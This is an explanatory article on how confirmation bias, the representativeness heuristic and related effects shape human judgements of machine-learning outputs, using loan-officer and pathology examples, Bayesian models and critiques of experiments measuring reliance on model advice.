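# Confirmation bias and the representativeness heuristic in human judgements of machine-learning outputs

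## The two biases and how their effect on judgement is measured

Machine-learning systems produce outputs such as predictions, scores, explanations and written answers, and in most settings a person then decides how far to believe them. Two habits of thought can distort that decision. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weight or interpret evidence in favour of a belief one already holds. The representativeness heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Psychologists established both in experiments unrelated to machine learning, and researchers have since applied them to judgements of model outputs.

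A loan officer reads an application and puts the chance of default at 40%. The bank's model then gives 60%, and the officer must settle on a final figure and approve or refuse the loan. An officer who already suspected that the applicant was a bad risk shows confirmation bias if they treat the 60% as proof but would have looked for mistakes in the data had the model given 20%. The officer relies on the representativeness heuristic if they decide mainly because the applicant moves house often and works irregular hours, much like their idea of a typical defaulter, and they give little thought to how few of the bank's borrowers default at all. Both can affect the same decision, and the file may show the same result in either case, a refused loan in agreement with the model.

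### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias takes three forms, and an experiment that shows one does not necessarily show the others. People can search one-sidedly, for instance by checking only the parts of a file that might explain a high score. They can see all the evidence but give too much weight to the part that supports their belief. They can also interpret the same kind of finding as sound when they welcome it and as flawed when they do not.

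The standard demonstration of one-sided search is a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down other triples with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the three numbers must be in increasing order. Six students announced the correct rule first, 22 announced a wrong rule first (most often that the numbers go up by two), and one never announced a rule.

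The six tried an average of eight triples before announcing a rule, and they often picked ones that conflicted with their own stated reasons. The other 22 averaged fewer than four, and 15 of them never wrote down a triple that conflicted with a reason they had given. Even after Wason told students that a rule was wrong, their next triple still fitted it more than half the time.

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, which applies this psychology to machine learning, attribute the difficulty to a "positive test strategy", in which people try examples that their hypothesis predicts will work. The strategy fails here because every triple that goes up by two is also an increasing triple, so 8, 10, 12 and all similar tests get a "yes". Only a triple like 1, 2, 10, which breaks the guess but fits the real rule, can expose the error. Wason built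 the task that way on purpose. If the real rule had been narrower than the guess (even numbers going up by two, say), the same strategy would have produced a "no" as soon as someone tried 3, 5, 7. Whether positive testing is a mistake therefore depends on whether the truth is broader than the hypothesis, which the person testing usually cannot tell beforehand. The students also had no stake in their guesses, which suggests that people can search one-sidedly even when they aren't defending a belief they care about.

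In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper studied how people interpret evidence. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, they picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Every participant read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. Participants saw each study's result first, then its method, criticisms of the method and replies. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither conclusion had the better method overall. Participants rated how well each study had been conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3.

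The experiment's more famous claim, about how people weight evidence, has weaker support. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points further against. But when they had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving in the direction it pointed. They diverged once they had details to criticise. Lord, Ross and Lepper also relied on participants' own reports of how far they had moved, and had no comparison group that read only one side. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence does happen, but infrequently. Later experiments randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence on each side and found that both supporters and opponents shifted towards the evidence, while still rating the study that agreed with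 them as better. A doctor might likewise call a contradicting prediction unreliable and still move towards it, so people's ratings of a model output are a poor measure of how they use it.

### The representativeness heuristic

Under the standard definition of the representativeness heuristic, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people judge how likely A is to belong to class B by how much A resembles B. This often works because common things tend to be typical. It fails when some fact changes the probability but not the resemblance.

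One such fact is the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the relevant population. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who enjoyed carpentry and mathematical puzzles and had no interest in politics.

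By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, swapping the proportions should have made the odds on "engineer" for any given description 5.44 times higher in the second group. A description rated 50% in the first group should have been rated about 84% in the second. The mean estimates were 50% and 55%. With no description, participants answered 30% and 70%, so they understood the proportions well enough. Yet when they read a sketch of a man named Dick, which Kahneman and Tversky wrote to reveal nothing about his profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, which means giving the base rate too little weight when judging an individual case. The five-point difference between the mean estimates was statistically reliable, so participants had not discarded the base rate entirely.

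In another experiment in the same work, students read sketches of schoolboys and ranked the fields each might later study. Kahneman and Tversky told some of them that such predictions are right about 55% of the time, and told others 27%. The second group was less confident in its first choices (a mean of 0.56 against 0.70). Its rankings were no closer to the base rates, though, so knowing that the evidence was weak had not changed how the students made them.

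In the Linda problem, resemblance leads people to contradict probability theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and bright, a former philosophy student deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and a feminist activist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first, but 85% chose it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

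Tversky and Kahneman then tried several ways to eliminate the error. When the first option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the combination higher. When participants were asked which statement they would bet on, 56% chose the combination. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. Medical expertise did not prevent it. Internists ranked the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung would probably have, and typically placed "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis" alone, because shortness of breath is typical of the condition. Over five problems of this type, the physicians made the error 91% of the time.

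Sample size also has no effect on resemblance. In the hospital problem from the 1974 article, a town has one hospital with about 45 births a day and another with about 15, and the question is which records more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys. Of the 95 undergraduates who answered, 53 thought the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The correct answer is the smaller hospital. If boys and girls are equally likely, it will have roughly 55 such days a year and the larger one roughly 25. A figure of 60% looks equally close to the expected 50% whether it comes from 15 births or 45, so a person who judges by resemblance has no reason to expect percentages to vary more in small samples. Psychologists call this insensitivity to sample size.

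### Whether the heuristics are errors

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that such heuristics are in general "quite useful" but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thought the emphasis on error was misplaced. On his view, which Kliegr and colleagues summarise as "ecological rationality", a heuristic works well in the settings it suits and produces bias when people apply it elsewhere.

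Part of the dispute is empirical. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, re-ran the engineer-lawyer problem to test a rival explanation, that people's use of base rates depends on how they picture the problem, particularly whether they see the description as a random draw. Gigerenzer also argued that several of the best-known biases largely disappear when a problem gives counts of cases instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the 1996 exchange on this point and sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme, but much less with the attempt to discredit the earlier findings. That seems fair given the Linda results. A change of wording cut the share of people making an elementary mistake from 85% to 56%, which shows that presentation matters a lot but still leaves a majority in error.

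The two camps expect similar problems when people judge model outputs. Kliegr and colleagues regard biases as strategies that evolved for particular situations, or as consequences of such strategies. They think biases are likely to affect how people interpret machine-learning results because that task is so unlike the ones the mind adapted to. The disagreement matters more for remedies. If the fault lies in a mismatch between the heuristic and the format, changing the format is the natural thing to try.

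### Weight of advice

To find out how much a model output changes someone's mind, experimenters usually ask for an estimate before the output and another after it. They then calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the person's first estimate and the model's estimate that the person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

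Suppose the loan officer starts at 40, sees the model's 60 and ends at 45. The weight is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 5/20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the officer kept the original figure, and 1 means the officer adopted the model's.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, report that the average weight people give to advice in experiments is usually 0.2 to 0.3. Their model separates people who decline the advice, adopt it outright or settle somewhere in between. The average doesn't distinguish between these responses. A mean of 0.25 could come from 100 officers who each move a quarter of the way towards a machine-learning model's estimate, or from 75 who ignore the estimate and 25 who copy it. A bank would want to treat those two situations quite differently.

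A worse problem for studying confirmation bias is that the measure misses the effect of model outputs that confirm a belief. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people gave low weight both to advice far from their first estimate and to advice very near it. Near advice mostly left the estimate unchanged but raised people's confidence. An officer who estimates 40, sees the model's figure of 41 and stays at 40 has a weight of zero, even though the model may have made the officer much surer of the decision. If the model's figure is exactly 40, the formula divides by zero and gives no result. Experimenters therefore need to record confidence as well. For yes-or-no decisions, they count overrides, which are final decisions that depart from the model's recommendation.

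The method also requires people to commit to a first figure, which they might never do at work. In *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, Himmelstein and Budescu examine whether this step itself affects how far people then move from that figure.

### Telling confirmation bias from its neighbours

A weight of 0.25 is not enough to show confirmation bias, because people generally overweight their own opinion. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that respondents tended to give their own view more weight than the adviser's. One way to separate the two effects is to vary the direction of the advice and hold its distance fixed. For example, among officers who suspect that an applicant is a bad risk and start at 40, some could see a model output of 60 and others 20, with the same stated accuracy. If the officers merely overweight their own opinion,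 the weight should be about equal in both groups. If they show confirmation bias, they should move more towards 60, which supports their suspicion, than towards 20.

Automation bias is following a machine's output despite available evidence against it. An officer prone to it would accept an output of 20 as readily as one of 60, even with contrary evidence in the file. When a wrong output agrees with the officer's own judgement, automation bias and confirmation bias both predict acceptance, so these cases cannot distinguish them. The two can be distinguished when a wrong output contradicts a correct first judgement. An officer who then accepts the output is showing automation bias, because confirmation bias would have led them to keep their first judgement.

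Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement even when the algorithm is more accurate. It depends on the source of the advice, so the test is to attribute the same 60 to a colleague for one group and to a model for the other. If officers give the model's figure less weight even when it supports what they already believed, they are showing aversion. Ordinary over-adjustment is harder to interpret. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, re-analysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, and found that participants who chose to use a model and could change ten of its forecasts made larger errors than the model alone. Aversion could explain that, but so could self-confidence or attachment to an earlier belief.

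Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even if they have no prior belief about the answer. Collins recounts Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with a rigged wheel of fortune. People who saw it stop at 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. To test for anchoring, an experimenter could place a random number next to the loan application. If estimates move towards that number regardless of what the officer believed beforehand, the cause is anchoring.

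The label "bias" is easy to misapply, though. In a 2022 experiment, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a model was 85% accurate. Its accuracy on the test set was about 66%, and the experimenters lowered it to 58% by reversing some of its predictions. Participants who followed the wrong predictions did worse, which the experimenters called anchoring bias. Collins objects that people who have good reason to believe the stated 85% are behaving sensibly when they follow the model, and that people can use information without bias and still make a bad decision. The objection also applies to confirmation bias. An officer with solid grounds for the first estimate should discount a contradicting output to some extent, so calling the discount a bias requires knowing how much weight the estimate and the output each deserved.

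## How a belief and a prediction should be combined

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much weight to put on an officer's estimate and on a model output. The main formal models of confirmation bias and base-rate neglect start from this rule and change part of it.

### Bayes' rule for one loan

Suppose that 8% of a bank's applicants default. The bank's model flags 80% of the applicants who will default and 10% of those who will repay. An officer picks up a flagged application and has not yet read it. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives the risk as

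$$\frac{P(\text{default} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{repay} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{default})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{repay})} \times \frac{P(\text{default})}{P(\text{repay})}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, which come from the base rate and equal 8/92, or about 0.087. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a signal appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. Here it is 0.80/0.10 = 8. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 0.70, which correspond to a probability of 0.70/1.70, or 41%.

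Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 applicants, 80 will default and the model flags 64 of them. The other 920 will repay and the model flags 92 of those. So 64 of the 156 flagged applicants default, or 41%. The flag raises the estimated risk about fivefold, but a flagged applicant is still more likely to repay than not. If the model does not flag an applicant, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 and the estimated risk falls to about 2%.

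In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues write the rule using a classifier's recall (the 80%) and false positive rate (the 10%). They propose that over-reliance on AI is a form of base-rate neglect, which can arise in two ways. An officer might implicitly treat default and repayment as equally likely beforehand, which gives odds of 8 to 1 and an answer of 89%. Or the officer might confuse the share of defaulters whom the model flags with the share of flagged applicants who default, and answer 80%. The researchers report no experiment to test this theory. An officer who accepts every flag to save time would make the same decisions without estimating any probability.

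### Exponents on the two terms

Base-rate neglect is usually partial, as it was in the engineer-lawyer problem. To describe it, economists attach an exponent to each term:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{likelihood ratio})^{c} \times (\text{prior odds})^{d}$$

When both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. An exponent below 1 pulls its term towards 1, where it carries no information, and an exponent above 1 exaggerates the term.

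The correct estimate of the flagged applicant's risk is 41%. An officer with *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 1 treats the prior odds of 0.087 as 0.295, as though 23% of applicants defaulted instead of 8%. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives odds of 2.36, so this officer puts the risk at about 70%. Another officer uses the base rate correctly but doesn't want to believe the flag, and so has *c* = 0.3. This reduces the likelihood ratio from 8 to 1.87, and the officer's estimate is about 14%.

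Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a review of this research, traces the model to Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*. Grether's participants had to guess which of two states, A or B, had produced a sample of six signals. Each signal was of type *a* with probability 2/3 in state A and 1/2 in state B. Grether set the prior probability of A at 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 and paid some participants a bonus for accuracy. Taking logarithms turns the exponents into coefficients that a regression can estimate:

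$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(\text{likelihood ratio}) + \beta_2 \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \beta_3 I_A + \beta_4 I_B + \text{error}$$

The terms $I_A$ and $I_B$ test for representativeness directly. $I_A$ equals 1 when the sample exactly matches state A (four *a*'s out of six), and $I_B$ equals 1 when it exactly matches B (three out of six). Under Bayes' rule, neither term should affect guesses, because the likelihood ratio already contains all the sample's information about the state. Grether found base-rate neglect among participants who were inexperienced or had no money at stake, with less clear evidence for the rest. An exact match generally pushed guesses further towards the matching state. Later support for this extra effect was weak. Grether's later experiments were equivocal, and when Benjamin pooled similar experiments, the estimated effect was close to zero,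 though too imprecise to rule one out.

The pooled estimates of the exponents are more reliable. For a single signal, *c* averaged 0.70 and *d* averaged 0.60, so people typically give too little weight to both the new signal and the base rate. These two errors nearly cancel in the loan example, where an officer with the average exponents would put the flagged applicant's risk at about 50%, but they do not always cancel. When the prior odds are even, there is no base rate to neglect, and the same officer's estimate would be too close to 50%.

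Benjamin treats the exponents as descriptions of people's answers in a given task, not as fixed traits, which seems right given how much they vary. In the pooled data, *c* was lower when samples were larger and when each signal was more informative. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found both errors in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. An officer might therefore make too much of a poor model's output and too little of a good one's, even with no preference about what either predicts. Economists have since fitted a version of the exponent model to the judgements of radiologists who see a model's predictions, and have modified Bayes' rule in a related way to describe stereotypes.

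### When the weight depends on the direction

A low *c* shows confirmation bias only if welcome outputs get more weight than unwelcome ones. Benjamin's term for this is "prior-biased inference", and the model for it lets the exponent on the likelihood ratio change with the direction of the signal:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{likelihood ratio})^{c_0 + k} \times (\text{prior odds})^{d}$$

Here *k* has one value for signals that support what the person already thinks more likely and another for signals that oppose it. Under confirmation bias, *k* is zero or positive for supporting signals and zero or negative for opposing ones, and at least one of the two values is not zero.

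The officer who expected repayment raised the estimated risk of default only to 14% after a flag. If that officer would have used the full likelihood ratio when there was no flag, lowering the estimate from 8% to 2%, the officer shows confirmation bias, because evidence for the expected outcome gets more weight than evidence against it. An officer who also applied the 0.3 weight to a missing flag would have lowered the estimate only to 5%, and would just be slow to update.

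Benjamin found three economics experiments that tested for this asymmetry when signals arrive one at a time. In one, by Charness and Dave (2017), participants saw six signals that were each right 70% of the time. They gave too much weight to signals that supported their current belief and less weight to signals that opposed it. The other two experiments found no asymmetry. But the tasks were abstract and the signals unambiguous, and psychologists generally think confirmation bias is stronger when evidence is open to interpretation.

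Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, built their model around that kind of misinterpretation. A person starts out thinking hypotheses A and B equally likely and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. Once the person leans one way, they read every agreeing signal correctly, but with probability *q* they misread a conflicting signal as an agreeing one. They don't know they are doing this. They then apply Bayes' rule faultlessly to what they think they saw. If $n_A$ signals seemed to favour A and $n_B$ seemed to favour B, their odds on A are

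$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \left(\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^{n_A - n_B}$$

Suppose an officer receives monthly reports on a borrower, 75% of which are right, and misreads half of those that conflict with the officer's current view. If the officer wrongly believes the borrower is in trouble, only 25% of the reports will point to trouble, but the officer will misread half of the other 75% and so see trouble in 62.5% of all the reports. More information then tends to entrench the mistake. Rabin and Schrag show that this happens whenever *q*, the share of conflicting reports that are misread, is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), where θ is the share of reports that are right. In this case the threshold is one third.

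The same numbers give the probability of a permanent mistake. From even odds, the first report is wrong 25% of the time, and the officer then has a 40% chance of never returning to even odds, so 10% of starts lead directly to a permanent mistake. The first report is right 75% of the time, and the officer then has a six in seven chance of never returning, so another 64% lead directly to a permanently correct belief. In the remaining cases, the officer returns to even odds and the process begins again. The share that ends in error is therefore 10/(10 + 64), or about 13%, however many reports arrive, whereas an officer who read the reports correctly would eventually reach the truth.

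People who misread evidence this way are too confident on average. In the example, the officer gives each report that seems to agree a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who knew about the misreading would give it a ratio of only 1.4, because the officer sees agreement 87.5% of the time when the officer's belief is right and 62.5% of the time when it is wrong. Even so, Rabin and Schrag prove that the hypothesis such a person favours is, on average, still the more likely one.

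The model fits one finding that Benjamin reports from a 1967 experiment, in which many participants who saw a single contradicting signal became more confident or did not change their confidence. It can't explain why people sometimes overreact to confirming signals that they have read correctly. It also probably suits some machine-learning outputs better than others. Rabin and Schrag expect less misreading where feedback is objective, such as answers to multiple-choice questions. By the same reasoning, an officer has much less room to misread a bare flag than a page of explanation.

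### Two different priors

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, the source of the anchoring experiment that Collins criticised, extended the exponent model to AI-assisted decisions. They separate the information that the person sees directly from the model's output:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{LR of the case data})^{\alpha} \times (\text{LR of the model output})^{\beta} \times (\text{prior odds})^{\gamma}$$

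LR stands for likelihood ratio. In their scheme, anchoring on the model means β > 1 and confirmation bias means γ > 1. Their experiments concern only anchoring, so they provide no evidence that γ exceeds 1 in practice.

This looks inconsistent with the account of base-rate neglect, which puts the exponent on the prior below 1. For the flagged applicant, an exponent of 0.5 gives 70% and an exponent of 1.5 gives 17%. If the same person has both biases, a single exponent can't represent both.

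The conflict goes away once the prior is separated into a statistic, the 8% of applicants who default, and the officer's personal belief about this applicant, perhaps formed at an interview. People can underweight the statistic and overweight the belief at the same time. Suppose the interview left a bad impression, and that bad impressions are twice as common among defaulters as among repayers. Combined with the base rate and the flag, this impression should bring the estimated risk of default to 58%. An officer who halves the exponent on the base rate and triples the exponent on the impression would estimate the risk at 95%.

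Suppose instead that the interview went well, and a good impression is twice as common among repayers as among defaulters. The correct risk is 26%, and an officer with the same two biases estimates 23%. Neglecting the base rate raises the estimate and exaggerating the impression lowers it, so the two errors nearly cancel. A nearly correct answer is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning, and an experimenter who recorded only final answers could miss both biases.

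Benjamin notes that researchers sometimes use "confirmation bias" to mean an exponent γ above 1 on the prior, but the evidence on statistical priors mostly supports an exponent below 1. Benjamin instead places the bias in how people treat new signals, which also gives a more sensible result in an extreme case. If a model flags defaulters and repayers equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the flag should change nothing. With γ above 1, the officer would still become surer of the original belief. With a direction-dependent exponent on the likelihood ratio, the officer's belief would not change, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

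### When it is rational to trust agreeable advice

All these calculations assume that the officer knows how accurate the model is. In practice users often don't, and the main objection to calling their behaviour biased rests on this. If a model's quality is uncertain, its agreement with a well-founded belief is evidence that the model is good. In economic theories of expert reputation, clients make the same inference about experts, so experts try to seem competent by telling clients what they already believe.

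Suppose that, after reading the whole file, an officer is 80% sure that an applicant will default. The officer thinks the bank's model is equally likely to be one that is right 90% of the time, for defaulters and repayers alike, or one that is no better than a coin toss. The accurate model would agree with the officer with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The coin toss would agree with probability 0.5. So the chance that the model is the accurate one becomes

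$$\frac{0.74}{0.74 + 0.50} \approx 60\% \text{ after agreement,} \qquad \frac{0.26}{0.26 + 0.50} \approx 34\% \text{ after disagreement}$$

If the model agreed with the officer, the officer should now rate it more highly and give it more weight on the next applicant. An observer could easily mistake this for confirmation bias. The same reasoning may partly explain, without bias, why Lord, Ross and Lepper's participants rated a study as better when they liked its conclusion.

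However, the argument justifies different opinions of the model, but not a different weight for this first output depending on its direction. Before the output arrives, the officer expects the model to be right 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%. A prediction of default therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 in favour of default, and a prediction of repayment has the same ratio in favour of repayment. The officer's confidence should rise from 80% to 90% if the model agrees and fall to 63% if it disagrees. With numerical scores, the distance between the score and the officer's estimate also matters, since a score far from a well-founded estimate is a sign of a bad model. This is one reason to hold the distance fixed when testing for an effect of direction.

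Confirmation bias arises if the officer uses the output twice, first taking its disagreement with them as a sign that the model is probably poor, and then discounting the same output because it comes from a poor model. In the example, this would leave the officer at 70% after disagreement, when 63% is correct, and at 92% after agreement, when 90% is correct. Rabin and Schrag make the same point with a teacher who marks an unclear exam answer. The teacher may reasonably read it in light of what they know about the student, but the mark is not fresh evidence of the student's ability. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) modelled this double use and tested their model online with research summaries about climate change and the death penalty. Participants' prior beliefs were related to how they interpreted the summaries, and more than half moved further from the average view, although everyone read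 the same material.

*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested whether people rationally infer a computerised adviser's quality from its advice. Participants guessed the colour of a ball from a jar in which six or seven of the ten balls were green. They knew that the adviser was equally likely to be perfect or to be right half the time. With seven green balls, the probability that the adviser is perfect is 58% if it says "green" and 38% if it says "blue". Among the 99 participants asked for these probabilities during the task, estimates differed between the two cases by only 4.8 percentage points on average with seven green balls, and did not differ reliably with six. About half did not change their view of the adviser at all. They nevertheless tended to follow its advice when guessing.

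So people could infer an adviser's quality from agreement, as the rational defence says, but in this experiment they mostly didn't. Participants were not paid for accurate beliefs about the adviser, which may have made them careless, and they had no personal opinions about the coloured balls they were judging. Bregolin and colleagues contrast their result with a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun (2024), in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it matched their own view of the best investment strategy. If people favour agreeable advice mainly when the opinion is their own, inference about quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

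### What an experiment has to show

An experiment therefore needs to show more than a preference for models that agree with participants to demonstrate confirmation bias. One approach is to remove the uncertainty about quality. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, told participants that their source of advice was 80% accurate and gave them no feedback on individual answers. If participants believe that figure, they can learn much less about the source's quality from whether it agrees with them. A more careful experiment would also ask participants how accurate they think the source is and calculate the correct response from their answer.

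The experimenter should also assign the initial belief at random, because people who already disagree may differ in other relevant ways. In Benjamin's example from the capital punishment experiment, some opponents may have long thought that studies with right-wing conclusions tend to be politically motivated. That view would have helped make them opponents, and would also lead them to discount the pro-deterrence study without any error of reasoning.

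Rabin and Schrag therefore put more weight on an experiment by Darley and Gross (1983), who showed 70 undergraduates a film of a nine-year-old girl in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood. Students who saw only this film put her reading level at an average school grade of 4.29 if the neighbourhood was well-off and 3.90 if it was poor. The others also watched a second film, the same for both groups, in which the girl answered questions with mixed success. Their averages were 4.67 and 3.71. The same evidence moved the two groups' estimates in opposite directions, although students were assigned to a background at random. Doubts about the source don't easily explain this. In the loan example, an officer who doubts the model should still become less sure of a belief when the model's prediction contradicts it, unless the officer thinks the model is wrong more often than right.

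### Agreement when errors overlap

These formulas also assume that the case data and the model output are independent given the true outcome. Multiplying their likelihood ratios, as Rastogi and colleagues do, is correct only if this holds. It will frequently be false, because a loan officer and a model often use the same application form.

Suppose that 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers have irregular incomes. An officer who notices an irregular income should multiply the odds of default by 4, which raises the risk from 8% to 26%. The model, which also relies heavily on irregular income, then flags the applicant. Among people with irregular incomes, it flags 90% of defaulters and 45% of repayers. For an officer who already knows about the income, the flag's likelihood ratio is therefore only 2, and the correct risk is 41%. An officer who instead multiplies the odds by 8 for the flag reaches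 74% and counts much of the same evidence twice, even without any bias for or against the model.

Agreement between a person and a model is less reassuring when their errors overlap. Suppose that an officer is right in 80 of every 100 cases and a model in 90. If the model's 10 errors fall mostly on cases that the officer also gets wrong, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if those errors fall mostly on cases that the officer gets right.

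| Model's 10 errors that the officer shares | Cases in which they agree | Correct when they agree | Model correct when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (independent errors) | 74 | 97% | 69% |
| 6 | 82 | 93% | 78% |
| 10 (complete overlap) | 90 | 89% | 100% |

As the overlap grows, the officer and the model agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. With complete overlap, an answer they agree on is slightly less likely to be right than the model's answers in general. False confirmation, in which a wrong model output reinforces a wrong human judgement, rises from 2 to 10 in every 100 cases. Disagreement becomes more useful, because when the two disagree, the officer is usually wrong. An officer who feels reassured by agreement and dismisses disagreement would therefore make poor use of such a model.

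Overlap also weakens the argument that agreement reveals quality. In the two-adviser part of their experiment, Bregolin and colleagues included an extreme case in which two perfect advisers always agreed, and so did two defective ones. A participant who saw only that the advisers agreed, and not which colour they recommended, would have learned nothing about whether either was good. A lender could create a similar problem by training a model on its officers' past decisions. The model would tend to agree with the officers whether or not those decisions had been right, so they could not use its agreement to check their own judgement.

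## Following predictions that agree with one's own judgement

Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumour sample, someone has to estimate what share of its cells are tumour cells, because each test needs a minimum amount of tumour DNA. If the estimate is too high, the test may wrongly come back negative. Pathologists usually make this estimate by eye, and their figures for the same sample often differ widely. A model can count the cells instead, but it also makes mistakes, some of which resemble those pathologists make.

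### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024), 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they saw the same images with predictions from a real cell-detection model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made large errors on some of the others. The researchers expected participants to accept a wrong prediction more readily if their own first estimate had been wrong in a similar way.

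The researchers' first analysis used 216 of the 560 assisted estimates. In these cases the final estimate missed the true figure by more than five percentage points, and the first estimate, the prediction and the final estimate were all above the true figure or all below it. The researchers related the gap between the final estimate and the prediction to the gap between the first estimate and the prediction. The slope was 0.61, so for every extra 10 points between the first estimate and the prediction, the final estimate was about 6 points further from the prediction.

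This looks like a preference for agreeable predictions, but the same slope would appear if every pathologist gave the model the same weight every time. If the weight of advice is a constant *w*, then

$$\text{final estimate} - \text{prediction} = (1 - w) \times (\text{first estimate} - \text{prediction})$$

and the slope is 1 − *w*. Suppose the model predicts 60% and a pathologist always moves 39% of the way towards it. From a first estimate of 50, the pathologist ends at 53.9, which is 6.1 points from the prediction. From a first estimate of 30, the pathologist ends at 41.7, which is 18.3 points away. The first gap has grown by 20 points and the second by 12.2, so the slope is 0.61 with no bias towards agreement at all. A pathologist who ignored the model completely would have a slope of 1. (As printed, the study's formulas take the two gaps in opposite directions, which would make the slope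 negative. The reported result makes sense only if both run the same way.)

Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could produce their result, so they added a second step to test for this. They separated predictions within 15 points of the first estimate from more distant ones, and estimated how strongly the final estimate depended on the first estimate and on the prediction. A fixed weight should give roughly the same figures in both groups.

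| Model's prediction | Cases | Weight on own first estimate (standard error) | Weight on prediction (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to first estimate | 78 | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.17) |
| Far from first estimate | 139 | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.06) |

This is a much better test, and the weights differ in the direction the researchers expected. But the difference between 0.60 and 0.43 is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the two estimated weights are independent. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the study reports no direct test of it. The weights for close predictions are imprecise because, when the first estimate and the prediction are nearly the same, it is hard to tell how much each influenced the final estimate.

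The way the researchers selected cases is also a problem. They kept only cases in which both the first and the final estimate were wrong by more than five points. Close predictions also had to be wrong in the same direction, but distant ones did not. Suppose the true figure is 40% and a pathologist first says 60%. If the model predicts 40% and the pathologist adopts it, the final answer is right and the case drops out of the analysis. If the pathologist ignores the model and stays at 60%, the case remains. Among distant predictions, the rule therefore discards some of the clearest examples of people following the model. A pathologist who adopts a close, wrong prediction of 70% is still wrong, so that case stays in. This could make people appear to give more weight to close predictions even if they treated both kinds alike. Selecting cases only by the first estimate and the prediction would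 avoid the problem.

The pathologists were also more confident when the prediction was close to their own judgement, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 when it was not. This fits what Schultze and colleagues found, that nearby advice mostly raises confidence. In these cases the pathologists were wrong, so the extra confidence was misplaced, but they could not have known that from the agreement itself.

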